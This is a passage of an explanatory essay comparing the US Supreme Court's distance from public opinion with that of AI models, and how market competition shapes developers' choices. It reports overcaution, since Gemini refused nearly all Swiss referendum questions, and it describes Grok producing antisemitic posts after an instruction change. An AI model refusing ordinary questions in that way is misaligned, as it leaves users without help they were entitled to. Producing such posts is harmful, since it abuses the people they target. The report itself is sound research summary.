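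Two years is fast compared with Dahl's longer disputes, but the Court still decides what the new words mean. In April 2026 it held that the Voting Rights Act did not require Louisiana to create a second district in which minority voters were the majority. Marquette Law School found that 51 percent of adults opposed the ruling and 49 percent favoured it.

A ruling on the Constitution is much harder to undo, because Congress and the states must amend the text. They have reversed the Court this way only a few times, and four of those are standard examples.

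| Amendment | What the Court had decided | Year of ruling | Year of ratification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eleventh | A citizen of one state could sue another state in federal court | 1793 | 1795 |
| Fourteenth | Black Americans could not be citizens | 1857 | 1868 |
| Sixteenth | Congress could not levy its income tax without dividing it among the states by population | 1895 | 1913 |
| Twenty-sixth | Congress could not lower the voting age to 18 in state elections | 1970 | 1971 |

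The Fourteenth Amendment followed a civil war, and Congress made Southern states ratify it before they could send members back to Washington. The Twenty-sixth was ratified little more than six months after the ruling it overturned, partly because state officials did not want to keep separate lists of voters for state and federal elections. Unusually, the burden of the ruling fell on the people whose votes the amendment needed.

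An amendment normally needs two thirds of both houses of Congress and then three quarters of the states. Thirteen states can therefore block one, and the thirteen smallest contain less than 5 percent of the population. No amendment that Congress has proposed since 1971 has entered the Constitution. In 2006, a proposal to allow bans on flag burning received 66 of the 67 votes it needed in the Senate. Because the two parties are so evenly matched, an amendment now needs the support of many politicians from both, and majority public support is far from sufficient.

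### Why divided lawmakers free a court

Political scientists use a simple spatial model to explain when the threat of reversal works. Every possible policy is a point on a line from 0 to 10, and everyone wants the outcome as close as possible to their own favourite point. For example, three lawmakers, such as the president and the two houses of Congress, prefer 4, 5 and 6, and the court prefers 8. All three lawmakers must agree to pass a law.

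If the court rules at 8, all three lawmakers would prefer 6, so they can agree to replace the ruling. The same is true of any ruling above 6. They can't agree to replace a ruling at 6, because any move to the left would be worse for the lawmaker who prefers 6. The furthest the court can safely go is therefore 6.

Going further could backfire. If the court rules at 8, lawmakers might bargain their way to 5, leaving the court three points from what it wanted when it could have been two away. Epstein and colleagues therefore expect justices to adapt in advance.

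Now suppose there are only two lawmakers, at 2 and at 8, and the court still prefers 8. A ruling at 8 would survive, because the lawmaker at 8 has no reason to help reverse it. So would any other ruling from 2 to 8. The court has gained this freedom because the lawmakers have moved apart, not because it has become more popular or more powerful.

This calculation does not include the public. If the median citizen is at 5, the united lawmakers happen to hold the court within one point of that citizen, while the divided ones allow it to settle three points away. A court also has more room when its rulings are formally harder to reverse. A constitutional amendment requires the agreement of dozens of state legislatures, and some of them will be near the ends of the line, so a constitutional ruling can be safe from reversal almost anywhere on it.

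The logic is sound, but researchers have had trouble finding evidence of it in the Court's votes. Clark describes conflicting findings on whether disagreement between the Court and Congress affects rulings. One reason may be that the model assumes lawmakers want to make policy themselves. Whittington gives the counterexample of George W. Bush, who signed a campaign finance law in 2002 while practically pointing out the provisions he hoped the justices would strike down. They upheld most of the law, but a president who wants provisions struck down is not going to punish the justices for doing it.

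### Ignoring the court

Judges depend on other people to carry out their decisions. The political scientist Georg Vanberg studied this dependence in Germany, whose Federal Constitutional Court can strike down laws but cannot make parliament write acceptable new ones. In Vanberg's account, politicians will evade a ruling if they expect to get away with it, which depends on how much voters respect the court and how easily voters can see the evasion. Judges know this, so they are more careful when politicians could defy them with little political risk.

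Vanberg's main case study is about public funding of political parties. All the parties in parliament gained from generous subsidies, the rules were too technical for most voters to follow, and legislators repeatedly tested the limits the court had set.

Politicians can also defy a court openly when they have little to fear from their voters. In 1995 Germany's constitutional court struck down a Bavarian rule requiring a crucifix in every state primary school classroom. Tens of thousands of people protested against the ruling in Munich, and before the end of the year Bavaria's parliament passed a law that kept the crucifixes up unless a parent objected for serious reasons. The court's weak position served a regional majority, though probably at the expense of the religious minorities the ruling protected.

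Many Americans suspect that their own justices make this sort of calculation. In Marquette Law School's July 2026 poll, 54 percent said that the Court was going out of its way to avoid a ruling that Trump might refuse to obey. But in February the Court had ruled 6–3 against his global tariffs, a decision that 66 percent of the public favoured. On Vanberg's argument, a court would be expected to rule against the government in such a case, because the ruling was popular and the public would have noticed if the government had kept collecting the tariffs.

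### When a coalition captures a court

In an extreme case of the spatial model, a single party controls every step of lawmaking and prefers 9, so a court is safe only at 9, wherever the public is. Versteeg (2026) reports in *Judicial Independence and Court-Curbing* that several established democracies have seen attempts to curb courts in roughly this way, and that courts sometimes resist successfully and sometimes lose their independence.

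Hungary's Fidesz party won about 53 percent of the vote in 2010 and two thirds of the seats in parliament, enough to change the constitution. When the Constitutional Court struck down a retroactive tax, parliament barred it from reviewing most tax and budget laws. Fidesz also took control of nominations to the court and enlarged it from eleven judges to fifteen. At the next election the party's share of the vote fell to about 45 percent, but it still won two thirds of the seats.

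Poland's Law and Justice party won only 37.6 percent of the vote in 2015, but that was enough for a narrow majority in the lower house. It refused to seat judges whom the previous parliament had chosen for the Constitutional Tribunal and installed its own. When the tribunal ruled against the changes, the government declined to publish the judgment. Within about a year the party's allies controlled the tribunal.

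In October 2020 Poland's Constitutional Tribunal struck down severe fetal abnormality as a legal ground for abortion, which had accounted for nearly all lawful abortions in the country. A bill with the same aim had stalled in parliament after mass protests. The ruling brought even larger protests, and most Poles opposed it in polls. By Dahl's measure the tribunal was obedient, since it agreed with the governing coalition on a major policy. But the coalition's success in controlling the tribunal had also moved it well away from majority opinion.

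### Goodwill as a shield

Public opinion helped protect the American Court in 1937, even though Roosevelt was popular and had huge majorities in Congress. Many people who liked him did not want him to control the judges, and in most polls that spring, more people opposed his plan than supported it.

Scholars distinguish between specific support, which is approval of what a court has been doing, and diffuse support, which is loyalty to the institution. Someone who is strongly loyal to a court may hate a ruling and still object when politicians try to punish the judges for it. Americans of both parties used to share this loyalty to the Supreme Court, and Davis and Hitt (2026) note in *Supremely Polarizing* that even the Court's decision to settle the 2000 presidential election did it limited damage.

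They do so less now. Pew Research Center's *Favorable views of the Supreme Court remain near historic low* (2026) traces the change in overall opinion of the Court, which combines the two kinds of support.

| Date | All adults favourable | Republicans and leaners | Democrats and leaners |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 1997 | 77% | 76% | 81% |
| July 2015 | 48% | 33% | 61% |
| April 2021 | 65% | 67% | 65% |
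| July 2026 | 45% | 69% | 25% |

Republicans' opinion of the Court fell in 2015, just after it legalised same-sex marriage nationwide and saved Obama's health insurance law, but most of them later viewed it favourably again. Democrats may do the same if the rulings change, but fewer than a third of them have viewed the Court favourably in every Pew survey since August 2022, shortly after it ended the constitutional right to abortion. In July 2026, Marquette Law School found a similar divide in approval of the Court's work, with 74 percent of Republicans, 22 percent of Democrats and 47 percent of people overall approving.

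Davis and Hitt find that the deeper kind of loyalty has also divided by party, with Republicans consistently more loyal than Democrats. People with less of this loyalty are more willing to limit justices' terms or add seats. Even so, Davis and Hitt judge that the remaining goodwill is "probably sufficient to stave off reform".

The political scientist Joseph Ura is less sure how long it will last. In an interview with Grossmann, Ura explains that for about twenty years, people who thought the Court too liberal were quick to disapprove of it, while people who thought it too conservative often still approved. Ura suspects that liberals still credited the Court for the civil rights era. The data have fit that pattern less well since about 2021. The conservative Court had relied partly on the goodwill of people who thought it too conservative, and they seem to be withdrawing it.

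The next Congress will partly test the spatial model and Clark's account. Democrats take control in January 2027, and most of their voters dislike the Court, so a burst of court-curbing bills is likely. Trump can veto them, and Democrats lack the two-thirds majorities needed to override him. Under the spatial model, the justices should therefore have more room than before, because a Republican president and a Democratic Congress will agree to reverse very few decisions. On Clark's account, if hostile bills alarm justices mainly as evidence of public anger, the Court should instead strike down fewer federal laws, even though nobody can carry out the threat. If no justice leaves, the same nine people will decide cases before and after the change, so at least new appointments won't confuse the comparison.

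## How far are AI models from majority opinion, and can developers move them?

Researchers measure how far the Supreme Court is from the public by putting the same questions to both, and they can do the same with AI models. Switzerland suits this comparison because its citizens vote on national policy several times a year. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) tested models on Swiss politics in two ways, with conflicting results. On a policy questionnaire, the models clustered to the left of parliament's centre. On real referendums, most models agreed most with parties of the centre and centre-right, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 matched the voters' decision in 47 of 48 cases.

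### A questionnaire and 48 referendums

The questionnaire comes from Smartvote, a website that helps Swiss voters find candidates who share their views. Its 75 questions include whether Switzerland should introduce a minimum wage of 4,000 francs a month, and most offer four answers from yes to no. Almost everyone elected to the lower house in 2023 had filled it in. Barmettler gave it to 72 models in German, along with arguments for and against each proposal, and kept the 66 that answered often enough. Barmettler then used a statistical technique to map 184 members of parliament by their answers, with the main axis running from left to right, and placed the models on the same map.

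All 66 models fell in one small region left of the Swiss parliament's centre. They generally agreed most with the Social Democrats and the Greens and least with the right-wing Swiss People's Party, but their average position was closest to two moderate parties, the Green Liberals and the Centre.

For the referendum test, Barmettler asked one leading model from each of nine developers to answer Yes or No on 48 national votes held between March 2021 and March 2026. Each model received the title and date of the vote and a short summary from the official booklet sent to every voter. Barmettler repeated the test in all four national languages and with longer extracts from the booklet, but the main results come from the short German version. Google's Gemini refused to answer 98 percent of the questions in that version, which left eight models.

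| Model (developer) | Answered Yes | Matched the voters | Same answer in all four languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (OpenAI) | 48% | 97.9% | 97.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 50% | 95.8% | 93.8% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus (Alibaba) | 45% | 85.1% | 83.3% |
| Command A (Cohere) | 50% | 79.2% | 77.1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 65% | 72.9% | 58.3% |
| Mistral Large (Mistral) | 17% | 70.8% | 50.0% |
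| DeepSeek V3.2 (DeepSeek) | 54% | 69.6% | 81.2% |
| Grok 4.20 (xAI) | 6% | 60.4% | 83.3% |
| Always answering No | 0% | 54.2% | – |

Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, answered No to 45 of the 48 proposals. Swiss voters had rejected 26 of the 48, so a program that always answered No would have matched them in 54.2 percent of cases. Grok matched them in 60.4 percent, because its three Yes answers all went to proposals that passed. We can therefore learn almost nothing from its score about how close Grok is to Swiss voters.

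Barmettler mainly attributes the conflict between the two tests to models becoming more cautious when a proposal is concrete. Left-wing parties recommend change more often than others do, so a model that rejects more proposals will agree with them less even if it hasn't moved to the right. Grok fits this explanation well, since it rejected 91 percent of the progressive proposals and 94 percent of the conservative ones, and Mistral's model fits it too. But the other six models answered Yes about half the time or more, so they were not generally reluctant to change things.

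### Did the models remember the results?

The models' training data probably included coverage of these referendums, and the prompts gave the date. Barmettler calls this the most serious problem for the comparison with voters, and tested for it by comparing votes held before and after a model's release. Command A's match rate fell from 80 percent to 75, and Llama's from 75 percent to 62.5. Neither fall is statistically significant, but each model had only eight later votes, so the test could have detected only a very large fall. GPT-5.4, whose score most needs explaining, was released too recently to be tested this way.

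Barmettler also argues that a model that remembered the results would give the same answer in every language, whereas Llama and Mistral often changed theirs. This is a good argument for those two models, but GPT-5.4 and Claude, the two that matched the voters almost perfectly, hardly ever changed their answers. Both also matched the result in 12 of the 13 votes in which the winning side got 55 percent or less, while someone in the middle of Swiss politics would expect to lose several of these. They probably scored so well in large part because they remembered the results.

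If so, memory may also explain part of the apparent move to the centre. Barmettler thinks it can't, because knowing a result does not determine which party a model agrees with. But GPT-5.4's answers matched the actual results with one exception, and they agreed most with the centre or centre-right, so any model that repeated the results would also look centrist.

The questionnaire is therefore the better evidence of where models stand, though it compares them with parliament rather than the public. Its results are also consistent with other studies. Barmettler cites a study of Germany's 2025 election in which models agreed with left-wing parties more than 75 percent of the time. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) tested three small open models on 239 statements from voting guides in seven European countries. The models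 mostly favoured a larger welfare state and more environmental protection and opposed strict limits on migration, but had hardly any consistent position on law and order.

### How American users see the models

Another way to measure distance is to show people a model's answers and ask what they think of them. Andrew Hall and two colleagues did this in 2025 and found, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business, that users overwhelmingly saw some of the most popular models as left-leaning. Both Democrats and Republicans saw the slant, though Republicans thought it was stronger.

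Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, ran a related study with newer models. They collected five models' answers to neutral and angry questions from Reddit about 20 divisive issues. Then 7,434 Americans gave their position on four of the issues and rated one answer on each, without knowing which model had produced it. The table shows average approval on a scale from 0 (strongly disapprove) to 1 (strongly approve).

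| Answer | People on the conservative side | People on the liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, default | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Gemini, default | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Llama, default | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| GPT, told to give both sides | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| GPT, told to argue the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT, told to argue the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |

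Liberals liked the answers from four of the five models more than conservatives did, by between 6 and 12 points on a 100-point scale. These gaps are modest, and even conservatives approved of the default answers on balance. But on school vouchers and legal protection for hate speech, conservatives liked most of the models' answers better than liberals did.

However, people can approve of an answer that doesn't express their own opinion. Stray and colleagues chose the issues that divide Americans most, so on some of them there is hardly a majority opinion. An answer that sets out both sides takes no position, so it can please both camps without being near majority opinion or far from it. If, say, the public is split 80 to 20, an even-handed answer gives the minority view much more weight than it has among the public. Supporters of even-handedness might defend that for other reasons, but they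 couldn't say it follows the majority.

### Moral questions

Models' moral judgments outside party politics show a similar tilt. Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, gave 21 models 116 short scenes that researchers had earlier shown to a sample of Americans, and asked them to rate how wrong each act was from 0 to 4. In one, a girl takes the car after her curfew against her father's orders. In another, an employee jokes with competitors about how badly his company did last year.

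The models ranked the types of wrongdoing in roughly the same order as people did. On average, the models rated cruelty, unfairness and restrictions on freedom more severely than people did, and disloyalty, disobedience and "impure" acts less severely. The gap was largest for disloyalty. American liberals differ from conservatives in much the same way. Kirgis suggests that in scenes about loyalty, being loyal often conflicts with being honest, and developers directly train models to be honest, so the largest gap may not come from politics.

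Kirgis also found that developers' larger and more capable models were generally further from the human average, while those from xAI, Meta and DeepSeek stayed closer to it. This would be worrying if it continued, but the newest models in the study date from early 2025 and the human ratings from about a decade earlier, so attitudes may have changed in between. An average rating also doesn't show what most people think, since a score of 2 could mean that everyone thinks an act is somewhat wrong, or that half the public thinks it is terrible and half thinks it is fine.

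In 2023, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues compared models with American opinion polls and found that training on human feedback had moved them towards the views of liberal, better-off people. Those models are now obsolete, but newer ones still lean in the same direction.

### Refusals and permitted uses

These studies all concern what models say on contested questions. A model whose answers are close to majority opinion may not be close to it on refusals or permitted uses. Two developers could have models that give the same answers to political questions and still disagree about whether to allow weapons work or sexual content.

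The evidence here consists mainly of refusal rates. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) tested six models on political requests. Llama 4 refused 9 percent of them, two Claude models refused 5 and 3 percent, and Grok 4 refused almost none. In the Swiss study, Gemini refused 98 percent of the referendum questions when it had only the short German summary, but 13 percent when it had the whole booklet. These figures show how often models decline to answer and how erratic they can be, but not whether most people would want them to decline.

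Measuring that would require asking a representative sample of adults about a list of refusals and permitted uses, as Jessee and colleagues did with the Supreme Court's cases. None of the studies above did so. Most adults presumably agree with OpenAI that a model should not give detailed instructions for building a bomb. It is much harder to guess what they think of a model that helps a tobacco company with its business plan, or whether they would want the developer or the customer to decide. Any claim that developers are close to majority opinion overall, or far from it, therefore covers only part of what they decide.

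### Moving a model with instructions

The simplest way for a developer to bring a model closer to the public is a system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives before every conversation. Stray and colleagues' figures suggest that instructions can have a large effect. By default, GPT-5.4's approval was 12 points higher among liberals than among conservatives. When they told it to write a short paragraph for each side and end by acknowledging the trade-offs, the gap shrank to one point, with conservative approval rising by eight points and liberal approval falling by three. Hall and colleagues likewise found that a small change to the prompt made many models seem more neutral. The default lean in tone and balance therefore persists at least partly because developers have not chosen to remove it.

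Moving a model towards majority opinion itself would be harder, because the developer would need to know what the majority thinks on thousands of questions. The model is not a reliable source of that information. In *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?*, Parikh, Cen and Podimata (2026) analysed nine model set-ups' daily estimates of how favourably voters viewed the candidates during the 2024 US election campaign. Compared with the polls, every model overestimated Kamala Harris's favourability, by 10 to 40 percent, while errors for Donald Trump were around 5 to 10 percent. Internet access did not fix the problem.

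### What developers test for

OpenAI and Anthropic both test their models for political bias and aim to treat the two sides evenly. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 questions on 100 topics, each phrased in five ways from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. Another model checks the answers for five faults, such as presenting political opinions as the model's own or covering only one side. GPT-5 scored about 30 percent lower for bias than earlier OpenAI models. Emotionally charged questions still produced moderate bias, and strongly liberal ones had the largest effect.

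OpenAI also estimates that fewer than one in 10,000 of ChatGPT's answers to real users show any political bias. Because most conversations have nothing to do with politics, this figure would be low even if a fair share of the political answers were slanted.

Anthropic tests whether a model helps both political sides equally well by giving it 1,350 pairs of requests. Both requests in a pair are for the same kind of help, but they are written from opposing political positions.

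| Model | Even-handedness |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 | 66% |

A Claude model did the marking, which is a weakness. To check its marks, Anthropic had GPT-5 mark a sample. The two models agreed on even-handedness 92 percent of the time and differed most over Llama 4. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs in which one answer was polite but did not do what the user had asked.

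Users may not see a model as balanced even if it scores well on such a test. Gemini and Claude scored well in 2025, but the newer versions that Stray and colleagues tested in 2026 pleased liberals more than conservatives. A model can help both sides equally with their requests and still lean one way when answering an open question.

### What the training data contain

A model already has tendencies before it is given instructions, and these seem to come partly from its training text. Developers first train a model on an enormous amount of text, mostly from the web (pre-training), and then on much smaller sets of example conversations and preferred answers (post-training). Few companies publish either kind of data, so Ceron and colleagues studied open models with public training data. They sampled documents from six collections and used other models to label each as left-leaning, right-leaning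 or neutral.

Most documents had no political leaning. Among the rest, left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every collection, by between 1.7 and 2.6 to one in the pre-training data and by about 4.5 and 6.3 to one in the two post-training sets. Ceron and colleagues then compared the positions in the data with the models' positions across eight policy areas and found an average correlation of 0.88.

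The correlations do not prove that the data cause the lean, since nobody changed the data to see whether the model would change too. Each correlation also rests on just eight policy areas. But the lean was already present, though weaker, before post-training. If the data are responsible, developers inherit a lean from the web and may then strengthen it with material they choose. Post-training would be the easier place to start reducing it, because there is less data to change. One post-training set was about 3 gigabytes, compared with about 4 terabytes for the same model's main pre-training collection.

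### Grok in 2025

xAI is the developer that has tried most openly to change a model's politics. In May 2025, after a change to its instructions that xAI called unauthorised, Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. In June Musk complained that Grok was repeating the views of the established media and promised to retrain it. In early July xAI added an instruction not to shy away from politically incorrect claims that were well substantiated.

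Within days Grok was posting on Musk's social network X, making antisemitic remarks, praising Hitler and calling itself "MechaHitler", according to a news report cited in *PoliticsBench* (2026), a study of models' political values. xAI deleted posts, withdrew the instruction and apologised. Musk wrote that several hours of work on the system prompt had not produced a satisfactory middle course. He blamed Grok's training data and promised to be more selective about the data for a later model.

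The changes had some of the effect Musk wanted, but xAI could not shift the model precisely. The *New York Times* put a standard set of political questions to successive versions of Grok that summer and found that its answers had moved to the right on more than half of them, especially on government and the economy. On about a third, mostly social questions such as abortion, its answers had moved to the left.

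Grok's later results are similarly uneven. In Stray and colleagues' test, a version from after these changes pleased liberals and conservatives about equally on average, which no other default model did. But conservatives liked it no better than GPT and less than Claude, so its balance came from doing worse with liberals than its rivals did. It leaned liberal on abortion and affirmative action and conservative on deportation and taxing the wealthy. On the Swiss questionnaire, Grok still clustered with the other models, to the left of parliament's centre.

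### How far a change carries

Grok's trouble is an extreme case of a general problem. Training or instructions aimed at one kind of behaviour may not affect others as intended. Jack Lindsey, writing about the priorities of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies how models work internally, said that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Alignment training is meant to give a model the values its developer wants. Lindsey added that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

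The political evidence is consistent with this. In both OpenAI's test and Stray and colleagues' survey, models did worse on emotionally charged questions than on neutral ones. In the Swiss study, Mistral's model answered Yes to 17 percent of the referendum questions in German and 82 percent in Romansh, although it refused many of the Romansh ones. A developer that checked only the German answers would have badly misjudged how the model treated other Swiss citizens.

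Some behaviour changes from one version to the next. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.8 is substantially more likely than Opus 4.7 to acknowledge opposing views in political discussions. Political positions seem to change less consistently. Barmettler compared 12 pairs of older and newer models on the Swiss questionnaire and found that six had moved one way and six the other. This is weak evidence that no trend exists, because a test with 12 pairs would usually fail to detect a trend even if three quarters of new versions moved in the same direction.

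There is better evidence that the models are similar to one another. Barmettler took one leading model from each of 19 families and found that pairs of them agreed 92.3 percent on average on the questionnaire, compared with 88.6 percent for pairs of politicians from the same party. Chinese models were no different from Western ones, at least when answering in German, and open models were no different from closed ones. Similar training data may be part of the reason, since Ceron and colleagues found nearly the same positions in pre-training collections from different developers.

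So far, competition among dozens of developers has not produced much political variety. They may all face the same outside pressure, or none may face enough to make it worth overcoming what their models learn from the data. Evidence from GPT-5.4 favours the second explanation, because a short instruction removed most of the gap between liberals' and conservatives' approval of its answers, yet OpenAI had not made that style of answer the default.

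## Toward whose opinion does competition for customers push a developer?

OpenAI has not made GPT-5.4's most even-handed style of answer the default, so it probably isn't losing many customers over the model's politics. If more customers cared, competition would push harder, but not necessarily toward majority opinion. In most economic models of shops, political parties and newspapers, a seller follows its customers, or only some of them, and a developer's customers may differ considerably from the public.

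### Leaving and complaining

In *Exit, Voice and Loyalty*, Hirschman (1970) distinguished two ways people respond to a firm, an organisation or a state that is letting them down. They can leave (exit), or they can stay and try to put things right (voice). Customer exit means users or businesses leaving a product. Someone who posts angry screenshots of a chatbot but keeps paying for it is using voice.

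A company can count exactly how many customers leave, but a cancelled subscription doesn't show whether the customer disliked the model's politics or its price, or found a rival better at writing code. Complaints usually come with reasons, but the people who complain may be unusual. Hirschman made a related point against the theory that two parties will both court the voter in the middle and can ignore their own extremists, who have no other party to vote for. CORE Econ's *Government as economic actor* quotes his reply that such people are "not powerless but influential", since they will try every other means of pressure.

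A later reply to Hirschman, *Taking Voice Seriously*, predicts that leaders will respond to unhappy members who can leave easily and to those who cannot leave at all, but less to those who can leave only with difficulty. Many of a developer's business customers may be in this last group. They could change models, but only after reworking and retesting their software.

### Two rivals and the middle customer

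The economist John Kay explains the standard theory of competing on position with two ice cream carts. If the carts are apart, each can win some of the other's customers by moving closer, and its existing customers will still reach it first. The carts end up side by side, although people would walk less if the carts were further apart. Hotelling introduced the idea in *Stability in Competition* (1929), and *Hotelling's Law* quotes his complaint about an "undue tendency" of competitors to imitate each other. Anthony Downs later applied the argument to political parties. *Spatial models of political competition* explains that with two candidates, the situation is stable only when both take the same position.

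Competition pushes political parties toward the median voter and developers toward the median customer. Suppose opinions about how a model should behave lie on a line from 0 to 10. Of every 100 adults, 30 are at 2, 40 are at 5 and 30 are at 8. The median adult is at 5, and two parties competing for these adults' votes would meet there. Now suppose two AI developers compete for paying customers, of whom 60% are at 2, 25% are at 5 and 15% are at 8. The median customer is at 2, so the developers would meet there instead.

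If one developer chooses 5 and the other chooses 2, the one at 2 wins 60 customers out of 100. The other does better by moving to 2 as well, where they split the market evenly. Neither then has a reason to leave, because a developer that moved to 3, for example, would attract only the 40 customers at 5 and 8. Competition, working as it should, has put both developers at a position that 70 percent of adults don't hold.

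This assumes that customers choose on values alone. If only one in ten would switch over values, and the rest choose on quality, price or habit, a developer that keeps an unpopular value loses at most a tenth of its customers. It also gives up the chance to win a tenth of its rival's, so between two equal rivals the total difference could approach a fifth of its customers. A developer with strong convictions, or one that finds its model hard to change, might accept that loss.

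### Who the customers are

Who the median customer is depends on how a developer counts customers. Developers sell subscriptions to individuals and access to businesses, and they let many other people use a chatbot for free. Suppose a developer has 1,000 subscribers who each pay $20 a month and one business that pays $30,000 a month. The business supplies 60 percent of the revenue, so if the developer weights customers by what they pay, the business is the median customer, whatever the subscribers think. Free users count for even less. The developer may save money when one leaves, unless that user brings in advertising revenue or might subscribe later.

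A business may also want things from a model that have little to do with the opinions of the people who talk to it. The manager who picks a model for employees or customers to use may mainly want it to avoid upsetting anyone. That would push a developer toward caution rather than toward the majority's view. OpenAI and Anthropic also let businesses change many of their models' defaults, so a business that dislikes a developer's politics can often change the settings instead of switching developers.

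A supreme court has only one country's opinion to stay close to, but a developer may have customers in several countries, which makes its target harder still to define. Suppose a chatbot has 60 million users in one country and 20 million in each of two others. In the large country 80 percent of users favour some position, but in each of the small ones only 30 percent do. Overall, 60 percent of users are in favour, so a developer that follows this majority contradicts most of its users in two of the three countries. It could follow its home country, its most profitable market or its users as a whole, and Hotelling's argument gives no reason to choose one over the others.

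### The customer who is about to leave

Even the median customer may have less influence than Hotelling's argument implies, because many customers will stay whatever the developer does. *Monopoly, Quality, and Regulation* (Spence, 1975) examined a monopolist that chooses its product's quality as well as its price. Spence attributed the market's failure to the fact that prices don't reflect how much quality matters to customers who would buy anyway. According to *Quality and Imperfect Competition*, such a firm sets quality to suit its marginal customers, who are close to not buying, and disregards what would be best for the rest. Veiga and Weyl reach a similar result for platforms such as newspapers and broadcasters, which cater to marginal rather than average users.

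In the example, the average position of the 100 customers is 3.65. Suppose ten of them, all at 8, would switch developers over values. The other 90 will stay regardless, so the developer has a commercial reason to move toward 8, away from its average customer, its median customer and the median adult. If the ten were at 5 instead, the same pressure would happen to bring the developer to the median adult's position.

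Competition could therefore push a model against the views of most of its users. American liberals like most models' default answers somewhat better than conservatives do. If contented liberals would stay anyway while irritated conservatives are thinking of leaving, a developer would gain by moving its model to the right, even if most of its customers were liberal. The reverse could happen if a developer's conservative customers were the loyal ones. Predicting the direction requires knowing the opinions of the customers who are ready to switch, which a survey of all customers would not reveal.

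### Why rivals may move apart

The story of the ice cream carts leaves out prices. The sellers in Hotelling's paper set prices, and Hotelling concluded that they would still move together. In *On Hotelling's "Stability in Competition"*, d'Aspremont, Gabszewicz and Thisse showed that this conclusion is invalid. No stable pair of prices exists once the sellers are close together, so "nothing can be said" about a tendency to gather in the centre. Two sellers with identical products can compete only by undercutting each other, so both have a reason to be different.

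Mullainathan and Shleifer (2005), in *The Market for News*, applied this to newspapers whose readers enjoy having their beliefs confirmed. Suppose readers' beliefs are spread evenly from −1 to 1. A single newspaper will slant its reports toward 0, provided readers are close enough together for one paper to serve them all. Two competing papers will slant toward −1.5 and 1.5, further out than their most extreme readers. Either paper could win readers by moving inward, but this would also intensify price competition. Unless the papers are already very far apart, the lower prices would lose it more revenue than the extra readers would bring in. A single owner of both papers would also make them different, but would keep both within the range of readers' beliefs.

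If readers instead share a belief, two rival newspapers will both slant toward it, and competition will only lower their prices. If readers want only accurate information, neither newspaper will slant.

Historical evidence suggests that rivals move apart. Gentzkow, Shapiro and Sinkinson, in *Competition and Ideological Diversity*, studied American newspapers in the early twentieth century and found that households preferred like-minded news and that newspapers used their politics to stand out from competitors. Competition increased the variety of opinion in the press, though the market still supplied less variety than would have been best.

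AI developers have not set their models apart politically so far, given how closely the models agree on political questions. Perhaps their customers share most of the models' views, but it seems more likely that few customers choose a model for its politics, so a distinctive political position would not let a developer charge more. Rivals can reduce price competition by taking different positions, but not when their products are free, so Hotelling's pull toward the middle should be stronger for free chatbots than for paid ones.

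### Whom newspapers follow

The best evidence that a seller's values follow those of its customers also comes from newspapers. Gentzkow and Shapiro (2010), in *What Drives Media Slant?*, compared the language of 433 American dailies with speeches in Congress in 2005. Republicans in Congress said "death tax" 365 times and "estate tax" 46 times, while Democrats said "death tax" 35 times and "estate tax" 195 times. Gentzkow and Shapiro used many such phrases to score how closely each paper's news reports resembled the speech of one party or the other.

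Gentzkow and Shapiro then tested whether readers cared about slant. Within the same metropolitan area, newspapers with a more Republican slant sold relatively better in ZIP codes where more political donors gave to Republicans. From these sales figures, they estimated the slant that would earn each newspaper the most, treating it as a local monopolist. On average, the newspapers' actual slant was very close to this estimate. Moving one standard deviation away from the most profitable slant would cost the average newspaper about 18 percent of its variable profit, though this figure is imprecise (the standard error is 10 percentage points).

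Finally, Gentzkow and Shapiro compared the influence of readers and owners across 429 newspapers. Differences in local readers' politics explained 22 percent of the variation in slant within states, while differences between owners explained 4 percent, which was not distinguishable from zero. After accounting for location and local politics, newspapers with the same owner were hardly more alike in slant than others. Gentzkow and Shapiro also checked whether the newspapers had simply persuaded their readers. They used local church attendance, which predicts voting but is unlikely to depend on a newspaper, and got a similar estimate of readers' effect.

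Readers probably account for a much larger share of the real differences in slant between newspapers than of the measured differences. Gentzkow and Shapiro, whose study people often cite as proof that the market decides, estimate that about 63 percent of the variation in their slant scores is measurement error. Correcting for that error would raise the owners' share too, but the readers' share would still be much larger.

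The study supports one part of the comparison with AI. When customers can recognise a product's politics and prefer their own, a profit-seeking company will tend to match their politics, and its owner's views may matter little. But following customers differed from following a national majority, because each paper leaned toward its own town. Papers in strongly Republican and strongly Democratic areas therefore moved away from the national political centre in opposite directions.

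Other parts of the comparison fail. Most of these papers had a local market, while a developer sells much the same model everywhere. Gentzkow and Shapiro had to leave out the four papers that most resemble AI developers, the *New York Times*, the *Wall Street Journal*, *USA Today* and the *Christian Science Monitor*, because they had no clear local market. Political news is also more central to a newspaper than political answers are to a chatbot, so 18 percent is probably far too high a guess for what a developer would lose. And a small average effect across many newspaper owners is weak evidence about a particular owner who wants to change a product's politics, as Elon Musk did with Grok.

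### When competition serves each user

A newspaper prints the same edition for everyone in town, but an AI model can behave differently with different users based on what it has learned about them. This personalisation could let a developer avoid choosing one position for all its customers.

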